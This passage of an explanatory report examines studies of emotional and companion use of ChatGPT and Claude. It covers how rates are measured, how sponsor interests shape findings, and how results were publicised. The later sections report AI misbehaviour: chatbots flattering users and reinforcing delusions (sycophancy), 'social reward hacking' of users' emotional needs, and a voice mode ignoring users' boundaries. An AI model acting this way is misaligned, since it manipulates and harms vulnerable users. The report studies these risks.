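| Chatterji and colleagues | Relationships and personal reflection as the topic | Messages, one from each sampled conversation | 1.9% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.03% |
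| OpenAI, October 2025 | Signs of suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts and implicit signs) | Weekly users; messages | 0.15%; 0.05% |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users; messages | 0.07%; 0.01% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe vulnerability of the user | Conversations | About 0.3% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Conversations | Under 0.1% |

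Anthropic says its 2.9% figure is in line with the OpenAI–MIT research, but the definitions differ considerably. Most of Anthropic's affective conversations involved interpersonal advice or coaching, and a request for help with a career change could qualify. OpenAI's 0.15% figure for attachment is much narrower. It covers people who seem devoted to the chatbot at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, so it is not an estimate of how many people use ChatGPT for comfort.

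The same messages can yield very different figures. Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and reflection, but emotion can turn up under any topic. They also sorted messages by what the user wanted, and classed 11% as "expressing", meaning that the user shared views or feelings without asking for information or action. Many of these messages were probably not emotional, since an opinion about a film would count. But a message that says only "I feel anxious today" would also count, whatever topic the classifier assigns.

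Sharma and colleagues measured risk, counting a conversation as having severe potential if it could badly mislead the user, whether or not it did. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, a news report, gives more exact rates of one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs and one in 6,000 for distorted actions, such as sending a message that the chatbot wrote and later regretting it. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Privacy restrictions limited the team to examining single conversations, so it could not see whether people returned to the same delusion day after day.

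The highest figure comes from a still broader definition, which counts requests for personal advice. University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that Anthropic found such requests in around 6% of one million Claude conversations. Health and careers each made up roughly a quarter of these requests. Only 12% concerned relationships, or about 0.7% of all the conversations.

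#### Who is left out

The sampling rules exclude some of the people and conversations of most interest. Chatterji and colleagues left out users under 18, logged-out users, anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages, and deleted conversations. These exclusions are mostly reasonable steps to protect privacy, but they probably lower the count of emotional use, because people have more reason to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a recipe.

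The researchers also drew one message from each conversation, so a three-hour conversation and a quick question counted equally. If emotional conversations run longer than others, emotional messages make up more than 1.9% of the messages those users send.

Use also varies by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same title as the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, examined conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Health and wellness was a leading personal use in all four countries, but other leading uses differed, such as self-reflection in Brazil and religious questions in Pakistan. A worldwide average can hide such differences, and OpenAI's English-only log study could not have shown them.

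Product design affects the figures too. Romantic and sexual role play made up less than 0.1% of Claude conversations, which Anthropic attributes partly to training Claude to discourage it. The company warns that companion apps may show very different patterns.

#### How accurate the labels are

Anthropic disclosed more about its classification errors than OpenAI did for EmoClassifiers. *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025) reports that three people labelled 100 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, for instance by submitting feedback. Claude chose the same conversation type as the human raters in 84.3% of cases. This is decent agreement on a difficult task, but it doesn't measure how many affective conversations Claude missed among the millions that were mostly about something else.

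As a second check, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of those it judged significant, 86% also fell into one of the affective categories. The rest often involved medical questions, dream interpretation or poetry, which Anthropic had deliberately excluded. The check shows that the categories are fairly complete, but Claude made both judgements, so it could have missed the same emotional conversations each time.

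*How People Use ChatGPT*, a critical blog post by Thoughtful Technologist, reports that Chatterji and colleagues validated their study's classifiers on only 149 public conversations and that the human raters often disagreed. Some of that disagreement is unavoidable, because people can reasonably differ over whether a message about a difficult boss concerns work or feelings.

False alarms become the larger problem when a condition is very rare, as OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its October figures. Suppose that 1,500 in a million weekly users are over-attached, and that a detector finds 80% of them, or 1,200. If it also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it adds almost 1,000 more. The published rate would be 0.22% instead of 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged would not be over-attached. A detector stricter about false alarms might miss most of the real cases, making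 the published rate too low. OpenAI does not give the error rates in the announcement and warns that its estimates may change materially.

### Why "rare" depends on the denominator

The share of people who have emotional conversations can be much higher than the share of conversations that are emotional. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a month, each with an independent 2% chance of being emotional. The chance that a person has no emotional conversations that month is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about 33% of people have at least one.

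If emotional conversations are concentrated in fewer people, that figure falls. All the cases in this table have the same overall rate of 2%.

| Who has the emotional conversations | Emotional share of those people's conversations | People with at least one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2% | 33% |
| One person in four | 8% | 20% |
| One person in ten | 20% | 10% |
| One person in fifty | 100% | 2% |

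In the top row, a third of users occasionally confide in a chatbot, which is probably harmless for most of them, while in the bottom row a small group talks to it about nothing else. A company that publishes only the 2% figure has not said which of these it observed. Phang and colleagues found a pattern closer to the lower rows, but among heavy users of voice, who may not resemble other users.

Anthropic did not analyse its data by user, so it cannot determine how much of Claude's emotional use comes from a few heavy users. It does report that no category of affective conversation averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user, and concludes that a few heavy users did not drive its results. But a random sample of conversations will include most people only once, even if they talk to Claude every day. Anthropic notes that the figure does not rule out heavy users, and that it could hardly study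 dependence without following individuals.

Counting people instead of messages can produce much larger percentages. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of participants' chat logs, tracks the share of people who had at least one exchange in which ChatGPT acted as a companion. That share rose after May 2024, from around 40% to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Most of this companion use was by voice. People who take part in such a study may be unusual, and a single exchange is enough for someone to be counted, but the result is compatible with companion use making up a low percentage of messages.

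Surveys also count people. *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, an episode of the university podcast Harvard Thinking, cites a study in which more than a quarter of American adults used chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, including nearly 40% of those under 50. These figures can be consistent with the 1.9% and 2.9% from the logs, because a survey respondent can answer yes after a single conversation, with any chatbot, months ago. "Personal" purposes may also include much that a classifier would label as practical advice. If 2.9% of conversations were affective and spread at random among users, 44% of people with 20 conversations would have had at least one.

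A better reason to doubt survey figures is that people misremember what they do, or prefer not to admit it. The logs avoid this problem, but neither source can replace the other. A developer could do much to reconcile them by publishing the share of users who had zero, one, a few or many emotional conversations over a month and over a year.

Journalists and commentators often report shares of conversations or messages as if they were shares of people. Tom's Guide titled an article *New study reveals how many people are using AI for companionship*, but the Anthropic study it covers counted conversations. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* infers from 1.9% of messages that "most users" treat ChatGPT as a tool and not a friend. That may well be true, but the percentage of messages cannot show it. The mistake can also make emotional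 use look more common. The University of Michigan article says that Anthropic's 6% amounts to tens of thousands of people, but it represents about 60,000 conversations in a sample.

In OpenAI's October figures, possible emotional attachment appeared in 0.03% of messages but among 0.15% of weekly users, a rate five times as high. Chatterji and colleagues report that 700 million people were sending 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. If October's volumes were similar, each person flagged for attachment sent an average of about five flagged messages a week, plus about 21 others if they wrote as much as the average user. Those other messages lower the rate when attachment is counted by message rather than by user.

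Sharma and colleagues cite more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, so even 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. That many show possible signs of unhealthy attachment in a single week, and about as many show signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The groups overlap, so adding them together would overestimate the total. The figures also don't show that ChatGPT caused any of these problems, since many people in distress would have been in distress anyway.

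When total use grows, the share of emotional messages can also fall while their number rises. Daily messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later. If the share about relationships and personal reflection had halved in that time, the number of such messages would still have almost tripled. The share was 1.9%, or about 50 million of the 2.6 billion daily messages.

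The share may also be rising. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, in conversations on which users gave feedback. They could not tell whether Claude had changed, its users had changed, or only the mix of people sending feedback had changed. Users gave conversations with this potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings to find harmful conversations could miss them.

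The length of the period counted matters for the same reason as the number of conversations. If the 1.2 million people who seem over-attached to ChatGPT are the same ones every week, they are a small group with a lasting problem. If half of them are counted for the first time each week, the total over a year would be more than 30 million. OpenAI's announcement gives only the weekly rate.

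## How a sponsor's interest can change what is found and published

A sponsor can shape what the public learns without falsifying anything. For example, OpenAI announced a weekly rate for the users it flags for over-attachment, but only the company has the records needed to work out how many different people it flags in a year. A sponsor may also influence a study's question, comparison group, outcome measures, data, analysis and wording, and the release of its results. Most of these choices also have ordinary scientific or practical reasons, so a choice that suits the sponsor is only weak evidence of its motives.

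### Who controlled what

Both March 2025 reports have the same eleven authors. The OpenAI researchers are listed as primary authors on the log study, and the MIT researchers come first on the trial report. Judging by the author lists and the statement of contributions, the two institutions divided control roughly as follows.

| Point of influence | Log study | Trial |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Mainly OpenAI | Shared |
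| Comparison group | Mainly OpenAI | Shared, using accounts that OpenAI configured |
| Outcome measures | OpenAI wrote the classifiers; MIT advised on the survey | Shared |
| Data | OpenAI only | OpenAI held the conversations and removed personal details before passing them to MIT |
| Analysis | OpenAI | Shared |
| Wording | OpenAI authors first | MIT authors first |
| Release | Joint | Joint |

Participants in the trial answered the questionnaires on Qualtrics, a separate survey service, so the four main outcomes did not depend on OpenAI's chat records. The two institutions jointly obtained ethics approval from WCG, a review board. Such boards check that the risks to participants are acceptable and that participants have agreed to them. They don't usually judge whether the researchers chose the most revealing comparison, and they don't require anyone to publish the results.

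In the three-sentence statement of contributions, the researchers don't say who paid for the trial, who had the final word on the text or whether MIT could have published over OpenAI's objection. They name no funder in the acknowledgements of either report. OpenAI's interest is obvious from the affiliations of four authors, but readers can't tell how independent the other seven were.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* discloses more. It lists each author's tasks, so readers can see that the head of the Human Line Project helped to prepare the data but did not carry out the formal analysis. It also states that the Wellcome Trust, which funds one author's doctoral fellowship, had no role in the design, analysis or interpretation. Readers have to take these statements on trust, but they are specific enough for a colleague to contradict.

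### Choosing the question and the comparison

Phang and colleagues describe the trial as a study of the negative outcomes of affective use, a subject a company would not choose if it wanted only good news. The two registered questions were narrower, and OpenAI could act on the answers by changing a voice or discouraging some kinds of conversation. A finding that people are better off using ChatGPT less would have been harder for the company to act on.

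Because every group used ChatGPT, finding no difference between the voice and text groups could mean that the chatbot harmed no one or that it harmed all groups equally. The trial report calls the text group the "control condition", which is normal usage but could mislead readers who expect a control group to go without the product.

A tenth group of the same size, without a chatbot, would have added only about $11,000 in payments to participants. It would have been awkward to run, because most participants already used ChatGPT and would have had to stop. But Zhao and colleagues later showed this was possible when they persuaded people to give up AI assistants for two weeks.

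Outside researchers cannot answer some important questions without the developer's records. Phang and colleagues discuss "social reward hacking", in which a chatbot exploits a user's emotional needs to serve its own goals. They write that "models (or their creators) may be incentivized" to do this, which is a notable statement from OpenAI employees. Neither study tests the idea. One test would be to check whether training on users' ratings makes ChatGPT more affectionate, but outsiders would need OpenAI's training records to do that.

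The log study's researchers believe that users should know about, and opt in to, any experiment on their emotional well-being. That is a good reason not to secretly vary ChatGPT's manner for millions of people, but it also means that OpenAI's largest source of data can show only correlations.

#### Why a weak study can suit the sponsor

When a company tests whether its product does harm, a weak study can work in its favour. Short trials, light use, comparisons between similar versions of the product and imprecise measures all make real harm harder to detect. A drug company testing whether its product works has a reason to avoid weak studies, since they can miss a real benefit.

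The OpenAI–MIT trial had several of these features, including short daily sessions and a four-week length. The two voices were also fairly similar, because they shared the same default instructions except for a few sentences about personality. The researchers had practical reasons to keep the trial manageable, but a design can favour the sponsor even if nobody intends it to.

### Measures and data

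OpenAI's researchers based the first set of classifiers on published work and available data, including material from tests in which people tried to provoke GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, into bad behaviour. These were sensible sources for finding known problems, but some of them were internal, so part of the evidence behind the choice of categories came from the company itself.

The results researchers choose to discuss can matter as much as the outcomes they choose to measure. In its survey of ChatGPT users, OpenAI asked whether using the chatbot had increased or decreased their desire to interact with other people, a question that bears directly on the worry that chatbots replace human company. Phang and colleagues chart the answers in an appendix but don't discuss them in their written summary. The summary does cover whether users see ChatGPT as a friend and whether they would mind a change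 of voice.

OpenAI also decided which of its records to combine. To protect privacy, the researchers linked users' survey answers to the classifier results but not to any other information about them, so they couldn't report whether emotional conversations were more common among teenagers, for example, or whether people who had these conversations were more likely to pay for a subscription. The second question matters because OpenAI would have more to lose by discouraging emotional use if those people were especially profitable.

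OpenAI removed personal details from the trial conversations, which protected friends and relatives who had never agreed to take part. But the MIT researchers could not check what had been removed, and heavy editing could hide some of the detail that a study of relationships needs. A count of the removals in each group would show whether this was a problem.

#### How the researchers estimated time

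The trial's best-known finding depends on how long people talked, which the researchers estimated from the timing of messages. If the next message came within a minute, they counted the whole gap as time spent, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds, according to Phang and colleagues.

This rule can rank people wrongly by time spent. Ten messages sent 50 seconds apart count as almost eight minutes, while ten sent 70 seconds apart count as two and a half, although that session lasted longer. The researchers compared the estimates with the true length of voice conversations and found that the rule worked reasonably well but tended to underestimate. They expected it to miss some of the time text users spent writing long messages.

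Phang and colleagues say they applied the same rule to text and voice to make the times comparable, but the trial report mentions rules of thumb only for the text groups.

If the errors are random, they weaken the observed link between use and outcomes. Suppose the true correlation between use and dependence is 0.20, and 70% of the variation in estimated time reflects real differences. The observed correlation would be 0.20 × √0.7, or about 0.17. Random errors would therefore make ChatGPT look safer than it is. But if the rule undercounts text more than voice, it could also distort the comparison between the two less predictably.

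### Analysis, wording and release

Researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument can analyse the same material in many ways. Vaccaro (2026) lists choices that researchers make when they run experiments with AI agents, including the model, the wording of the prompts, the settings and whether to redesign the experiment after seeing the results. Another attempt takes little effort, and there are few norms for reporting how many were made. Researchers can therefore easily exploit these choices, and outsiders would find it hard to tell.

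The OpenAI–MIT trial tested people, not AI agents, but the classifiers raise a similar problem. Phang and colleagues built their second set of classifiers after seeing early results from the first. They acknowledge that the classifiers' accuracy depends on the model that runs them. For the trial conversations, the team used one OpenAI product, GPT-4o, to judge the emotional content of another's replies.

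In the main text of the log report, the researchers show the same subset of classifiers throughout and put the others in the appendix. This makes it harder to pick the most flattering ones for each chart, although they still had to choose the subset.

The two reports give inconsistent accounts of which participants the team excluded. The trial report describes a minimum average of ten messages per session, while Phang and colleagues describe a minimum of ten conversations in the assigned mode over the whole study. These rules could exclude different people. Someone with 28 conversations of six messages each would fail the first and pass the second. The team may have applied both rules and mentioned only one in each report, or one description may be out of date.

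#### Where the wording puts the emphasis

Some of the wording is unclear in a way that benefits no one, including the sponsor. In one summary sentence, Phang and colleagues write both that voice users did better than text users after controlling for time spent and that the difference "largely goes away when taking usage duration into account". They may mean that the advantage fades among heavy users, which would fit what they write elsewhere.

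The public announcement has a clearer slant. OpenAI mentions long daily use alongside a tendency to become attached in relationships and a view of the AI as a friend, and correctly adds that the trial can't establish causation for these factors. But the longer sessions with the engaging voice suggest that time spent depends on the chatbot as well as the user, and that OpenAI can influence it by changing how the chatbot behaves.

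In the version that MIT Media Lab published, the two institutions also write that ChatGPT isn't designed to replace or mimic human relationships, but that people "may choose to use it that way". They mention its conversational style as a reason, but the wording puts more weight on the user's choice than on the company's design decisions.

#### Publishing before review

OpenAI and MIT released both reports before peer review, according to *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, a news article on the MIT Media Lab's website. In it, Cathy Mengying Fang, the trial's first author, cautions against drawing firm conclusions from the link between heavier use and loneliness.

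Quick release has advantages. OpenAI surveyed its users in mid-November 2024 and published the results about four months later, so it can hardly have withheld them for long. Outsiders could also examine the trial's tables, including the suspect standard errors, without waiting for a journal. But the apparent benefits of voice reached the public before the researchers had revised that part of the analysis.

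A sponsor has the most control over whether results are released when nobody else knows the study exists. It can decline to start a follow-up, stop one halfway, or keep the results for internal use, and the published reports would show none of this.

### Evidence that sponsorship changes results

Counting researchers' ties to industry is much easier than measuring the effects of those ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* is good evidence that such ties are common, but not that studies with ties reach different conclusions from those without them. Companies may also approach researchers who already agree with them, in which case the tie would result from the researcher's views rather than cause them.

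Leaks, such as that of Meta's research on Instagram and teenagers, show that a company can have unwelcome findings that the public doesn't see. We can't tell from leaks how often this happens, because unpublished studies stay unknown unless someone leaks them.

The best comparison would be between sponsored and independent studies of the same product and question. Medicine has enough drug trials to make such comparisons, and company-funded trials have tended to report favourable results more often than others. This is a good reason for caution about chatbot research, but the difference may not be the same size there, because drug companies usually hope to find an effect, whereas a chatbot company that studies loneliness would usually prefer to find none. Chatbots also change quickly, so the product may be different by the time independent researchers repeat a company's study.

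There are still too few comparable trials of chatbots and loneliness to calculate how much the results of developer-funded and independent studies differ. With more trials, researchers would still have to separate the effect of sponsorship from differences in study design. A developer can vary the chatbot's personality in ways that outsiders can't, so developers and independent researchers may study different questions.

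### How much a selected result should change one's mind

A simple calculation can show how much selective publication matters. Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot harms its users. A study will detect real harm 80% of the time, and will give a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no harm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

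*P(harm | result) = P(result | harm) × P(harm) / [P(result | harm) × P(harm) + P(result | no harm) × P(no harm)]*

A null result occurs 20% of the time if the harm is real and 95% of the time if it isn't. If the prior probability of harm is 50%, one null result lowers it to (0.20 × 0.5) / (0.20 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 17%.

Now suppose that the sponsor ran five independent studies and would publish one null result if it had any. If the harm is real, the chance that all five studies detect it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance of at least one null. Without harm, at least one null is almost certain. A reader who knows about the other studies should lower the probability of harm only to 0.67 / (0.67 + 1.00), or about 40%.

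| Studies the sponsor ran | Probability of harm after it publishes one null result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 27% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 47% |

A published null result provides almost no information if the sponsor made ten hidden attempts before it, because the sponsor could probably have produced a null result whether or not there was a real effect. This holds even if the data and the honest analysis are identical to those of a study with no hidden attempts.

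Readers usually don't know how many studies a company ran. A reader who thinks there is a one in four chance that it ran five, and otherwise assumes it ran one, should arrive at about 25%. Mild suspicion is therefore a reason to trust the result moderately less, but not to ignore it.

Analyzing a single dataset in several ways can have a similar effect. A company that tries five questionnaires or five exclusion rules is more likely to find a reassuring result than if it tried only one. The increase is smaller than with five separate studies, because analyses of the same people tend to agree.

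A weak study can mislead readers as much as hidden studies can. If a short trial with light use would detect real harm only 30% of the time, one null result lowers the probability of harm from 50% to 42%. That result is slightly less informative than the null result selected from five stronger studies, even though the sponsor has hidden nothing.

#### Findings against interest

A published finding of harm occurs 80% of the time if harm is real and 5% of the time if it isn't, so it raises the probability that harm is real to 0.80 / 0.85, or about 94%.

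The publisher's reluctance doesn't change this figure. Suppose a company releases only one in ten of its findings of harm, and is equally reluctant whether they are true or false. The chance that it publishes a finding of harm falls from 80% to 8% if the harm is real, and from 5% to 0.5% if it isn't, but the ratio between the two stays the same. An unwelcome result from a company is more convincing than one from a critic who is looking for harm, because the critic may have published only the results that showed it. If a critic ran five studies and published one that found harm, the probability that the harm is real would rise to only about 82%.

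A company can mislead readers by publishing an unwelcome finding in place of a worse one. Suppose readers already accept that there is some harm and think it equally likely to be severe or mild. A study finds mild harm 40% of the time when the harm is severe and 90% of the time when it is mild. One such finding lowers the probability of severe harm from 50% to 31%. But if the company ran five studies and published only the mildest result, the probability falls only to 48%, so readers learn that the company will admit some harm but very little about how severe it is.

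These figures also apply only to studies that rarely give false alarms. The link between heavy use and worse outcomes in the OpenAI–MIT trial doesn't meet that condition, because lonely people may choose to talk to the chatbot longer. If this self-selection alone would produce such a link half the time, the finding raises the probability of harm from 50% to 62%, not 94%. OpenAI didn't suppress the finding, but its decision to publish doesn't help establish whether self-selection produced the link.

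#### When many studies accumulate

Selective publication can do more damage to a body of research. Suppose that the harm is real but hard to find, so that each study has a 30% chance of detecting it, compared with a 5% chance of reporting harm if there were none. Independent researchers publish ten studies, and three find harm. A reader who initially put the probability of harm at 50% should raise it to about 96% after combining all ten results.

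A company then runs 20 similar studies. Six find harm and 14 do not, and it publishes only the 14. Each published result is genuine, but a reader who treats the 24 published studies as the complete record will put the probability of harm at about 26%. If the company had published all 20, the reader would have concluded from the combined evidence that harm was almost certain.

A company can also bias the evidence without hiding anything, by funding more of the research it already favors. Suppose that chatbot use causes a certain harm. Ten research groups run short studies, which detect it 30% of the time, and ten run longer studies, which detect it 80% of the time. If each group publishes one study, about 11 of the 20 (55%) will find harm. If company grants allow the groups running short studies to publish three each, about 17 of the 40 (43%) will find harm, even though no researcher has changed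 a method or a conclusion to please the sponsor.

Readers can partly correct for a sponsor's influence by weighing the strength of each study's design instead of counting studies for and against. This helps when sponsors fund some kinds of study more than others, because readers can see how long a study ran, but it doesn't help much with results that are never published.

### What the safeguards close and leave open

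Preregistration lets outsiders notice if the researchers change the trial's questions or main outcomes, but it can't broaden a narrow question or supply a missing comparison group. Phang and colleagues mention registration only for the trial, which leaves them more freedom over what to measure and emphasise in the log study.

A registration can also help expose selective publication, if it is public from the start. Suppose readers know that a company has run a study and that it publishes only null results. If no result appears, they can infer that the study found harm, and should raise the probability to 94% in the first example. Readers who don't know about the study can't infer anything. In practice, a missing result would be weaker evidence, because companies stop studies for many innocent reasons, but it would still prompt questions.

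OpenAI released its classifier questions but not its data. Researchers can criticize the definitions and suggest better wording, as Phang and colleagues invited them to do, but they can't see which ChatGPT conversations received which label.

MIT's involvement gives the trial some protection, because the university researchers have their own reputations to consider. A company would find it harder to drop an embarrassing result when another institution has the data. How much harder depends on the agreement between the company and MIT, especially any right to delay or approve publication. The two reports contain no details of that agreement.

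The unwelcome results are the best evidence that OpenAI didn't simply filter out bad news. Besides the link with heavy use, the first version of the trial report included an automated count in which the engaging voice ignored users' boundaries in about 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text. The researchers suggested that this might be partly because voice conversations can cut people off. They also proposed that a chatbot could become more emotionally distant as someone used it more, and encourage that person to see other people. A company interested only in keeping people talking would be unlikely to want that advice in a paper with its name on it.

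The later revision also went against OpenAI's interest, because it removed the apparent benefits of voice, a fairly new feature the company was selling. This counts against the idea that the partnership protected every favourable finding.

These results make it unlikely that OpenAI suppressed everything unwelcome. They are less reassuring about studies it may have chosen not to run, or comparisons it may have made only internally. A public list of every study a developer starts on emotional use, including abandoned ones, would address part of that problem by letting readers distinguish a company that ran one study and found nothing from one that ran five and published the best. In the first example, the chance of harm is 17% for the former and 40% for the latter.

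## How the findings are used in publicity, policy and court

Most people who know the results of the two March 2025 reports probably learned them from OpenAI and MIT's joint announcement or from news stories about it. OpenAI and MIT mainly emphasized that emotional use was rare, while journalists focused on loneliness. The researchers' own emphasis differed somewhat from both.

### The announcement and the reports behind it

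Phang and colleagues begin their list of findings with the link between very heavy use and signs of emotional dependence and lower socialisation. In their announcement, OpenAI and MIT put this result fifth of six and treated "duration of usage" as one of several "personal factors", along with emotional needs and perceptions of AI. But Phang and colleagues found that time spent using ChatGPT predicted emotional engagement with it better than anything else they examined.

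Other statements in the announcement also differ from the reports.

| Subject | Announcement | Reports of March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the log study | "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" | About 36 million classifications of over 3 million conversations |
| Long use of voice | Worse outcomes with prolonged daily use | A significantly steeper decline than with text for the neutral voice only |
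| Non-personal conversations | "tended to increase emotional dependence" | No significant difference on average, but a steeper rise with longer use |
| Engaging voice | No more negative outcomes than with the other versions | The same, but people also talked 42% longer than by text, and the voice ignored their boundaries more often |
| Lack of a group without a chatbot | Not among the limitations | First limitation in the trial report |

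Two of these differences, the statements about long use of voice and about non-personal conversations, make ChatGPT look slightly worse than the results justified, which suggests hasty simplification more than a consistent slant in OpenAI's favour. The figure of 40 million, probably a count of labels, makes the log study sound more authoritative, but extra labels on the same conversations don't enlarge the sample.

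OpenAI and MIT are candid about most of the limitations. They list the lack of peer review, the imperfect classifiers, the reliance on self-reports and the short duration, and they advise against generalising the results. But they don't list the lack of a comparison group, the limitation that bears most directly on whether ChatGPT is good or bad for people. This wasn't hidden, since both reports discuss it and Fang raised it with Bloomberg.

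Two of the six findings, on voice and on conversation topic, rest on differences that Fang and colleagues no longer found significant in their revised report.

### Loneliness in the headlines

Bloomberg's story, which the newspaper Gulf News republished, opens with the link between heavier use and loneliness and mentions only in the second half that emotional use is rare. It is accurate about the 3 million conversations and the lack of peer review. But it wrongly reports that "very few people" use ChatGPT for emotional conversations. The researchers had found that few conversations were emotional, not that few people had them.

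MIT Media Lab's page of press coverage, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being in ChatGPT*, lists seven headlines. Four mention loneliness or lonely people, and none mentions that emotional use was rare. New Atlas described heavy use as "tied to" loneliness and dependence, which is fair. Gizmodo's headline said lonely people were even sadder after using chatbots, although participants in the trial became slightly less lonely on average. Vice's headline described heavy users as becoming "emotionally addicted", which few participants' scores would support. The lab put these headlines on its own site without correcting them. Academics also benefit from attention, so the developer isn't the only party with an interest in how the findings are presented.

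In the Fortune article *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely*, Nolan (2025) repeated the figure of nearly 40 million interactions and quoted the trial's abstract as if it summarised both studies. The loneliness finding came from 981 people, because only the trial measured whether anyone became lonelier, but a reader of the article could easily conclude that it came from tens of millions of interactions.

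Platformer made a different mistake, describing the log study as an analysis of more than 4 million conversations from 4,076 people who had agreed to take part. The 4,076 figure is the number of survey replies. OpenAI classified conversations from a larger group of users, who had not volunteered for the study.

Platformer also interpreted the results as suggesting that lonely people seek out chatbots, rather than that chatbots make people lonely. The trial gives this some support, since participants who were lonelier at the start showed more affective cues in their conversations. But it doesn't rule out the possibility that chatbots also make people lonelier.

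The release brought OpenAI little good publicity. The company earned some praise for openness, but people who saw only the headlines would have concluded that its product was bad for them, which the evidence was too weak to show. It is therefore hard to believe that OpenAI published the studies mainly for flattering coverage. It could still have benefited later if it cited the research when critics asked what it was doing about emotional harm.

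### What happened inside OpenAI

The best account of how OpenAI used the findings is a November 2025 New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that the company began the research because of Advanced Voice Mode, unveiled in May 2024. Outside testers had thanked the new voice more often than the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment before. If that is right, the company did not select this study from earlier ones, which removes one worry about selective publication.

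The safety researchers told the newspaper that the study had given them the idea of prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. They weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. The idea made no progress until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

The colleagues' doubts were reasonable, because the trial's effects were small and the link with heavy use was only a correlation. But a break reminder is cheap, easy to remove and unlikely to hurt anyone, so a company doesn't need strong evidence to try one. Platformer had recommended much the same thing in the week the studies came out, and OpenAI's announcement had called the research "a critical first step". Research can be worth publicising without justifying a major redesign, but it is harder to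 see why these studies were too weak to justify a reminder.

A second episode that spring offers stronger evidence on whether the research influenced the product. Phang and colleagues had named sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree, as one way a model might exploit people's social needs to get better ratings. OpenAI then released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that it reinforced some users' delusions, and soon withdrew it. *Moral hazard*, a New York Times essay reprinted by DT Next, reports that the company later admitted it had not tested for sycophancy. Steven Adler, who wrote the essay and led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, puts the cost of such a test at less than $10 of computing.

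The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to that spring's model. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the newspaper's reporting, says managers overruled the team after A/B tests. In these tests, which compare the behaviour of users given different versions, people with the new version kept coming back. OpenAI was treating frequent use as a sign of success, although its researchers had just linked very heavy use to worse outcomes.

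The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, so their account doesn't depend on one aggrieved person. But employees who talk to a newspaper may be more critical than those who don't, and they may not have known all the reasons for a decision. The reporters also wrote that the same MIT lab later found that a new OpenAI model did significantly better in simulated mental health crises. It still had trouble responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots, which is close to the problem that the March studies had raised.

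### OpenAI's claim to have reduced the risks

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had "mitigated" ChatGPT's mental health problems and would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that ChatGPT's restrictions had made it less enjoyable and promised a version closer to "what people liked about 4o". Participants in the OpenAI–MIT trial had used GPT-4o. After a backlash, Altman said that the change was about freedom for adults and did not weaken mental health safeguards, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI said it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would treat doubtful cases as under 18.

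Adler replied that OpenAI should prove it, though he didn't claim to know that the risks remained. GMX quoted him as complaining that ordinary people could do little but "take the AI companies at their word". He asked for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety problems.

Later that month, OpenAI published estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, psychosis or mania. Adler called this a small step but objected, in words quoted by the AI and misinformation newsletter Deepfake Watch, that the figures came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". A rate of 0.15% could mean that the problem had halved or doubled since the spring. Deepfake Watch itself dismissed the figures as "corporate theater". That seems too harsh, because outsiders can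 compare later figures with these if OpenAI keeps publishing them and doesn't change how it counts.

A fall in the share of users in distress wouldn't justify OpenAI's word "mitigated" either, because that share depends on who uses ChatGPT. It could also stay level while the chatbot became much better at helping those users. To support the word, OpenAI would have to show how often ChatGPT responded badly before and after its changes, using the same test each time. The MIT result on simulated crises is evidence of this sort, but it covers how the model behaves in a test, not what happens to people who talk to it for months.

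Critics have also used the October figures. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), a report on a woman's death, multiplies the 0.15% rate for suicidal planning or intent by 900 million weekly users to get more than 1.35 million people a week. The arithmetic is right, but the rate dates from the previous autumn, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, and nobody outside the company can say whether it still held. If the number of people in this group had stayed at 1.2 million while the user base grew, the rate would have fallen to 0.13%. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a new figure.

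### Regulators and courts

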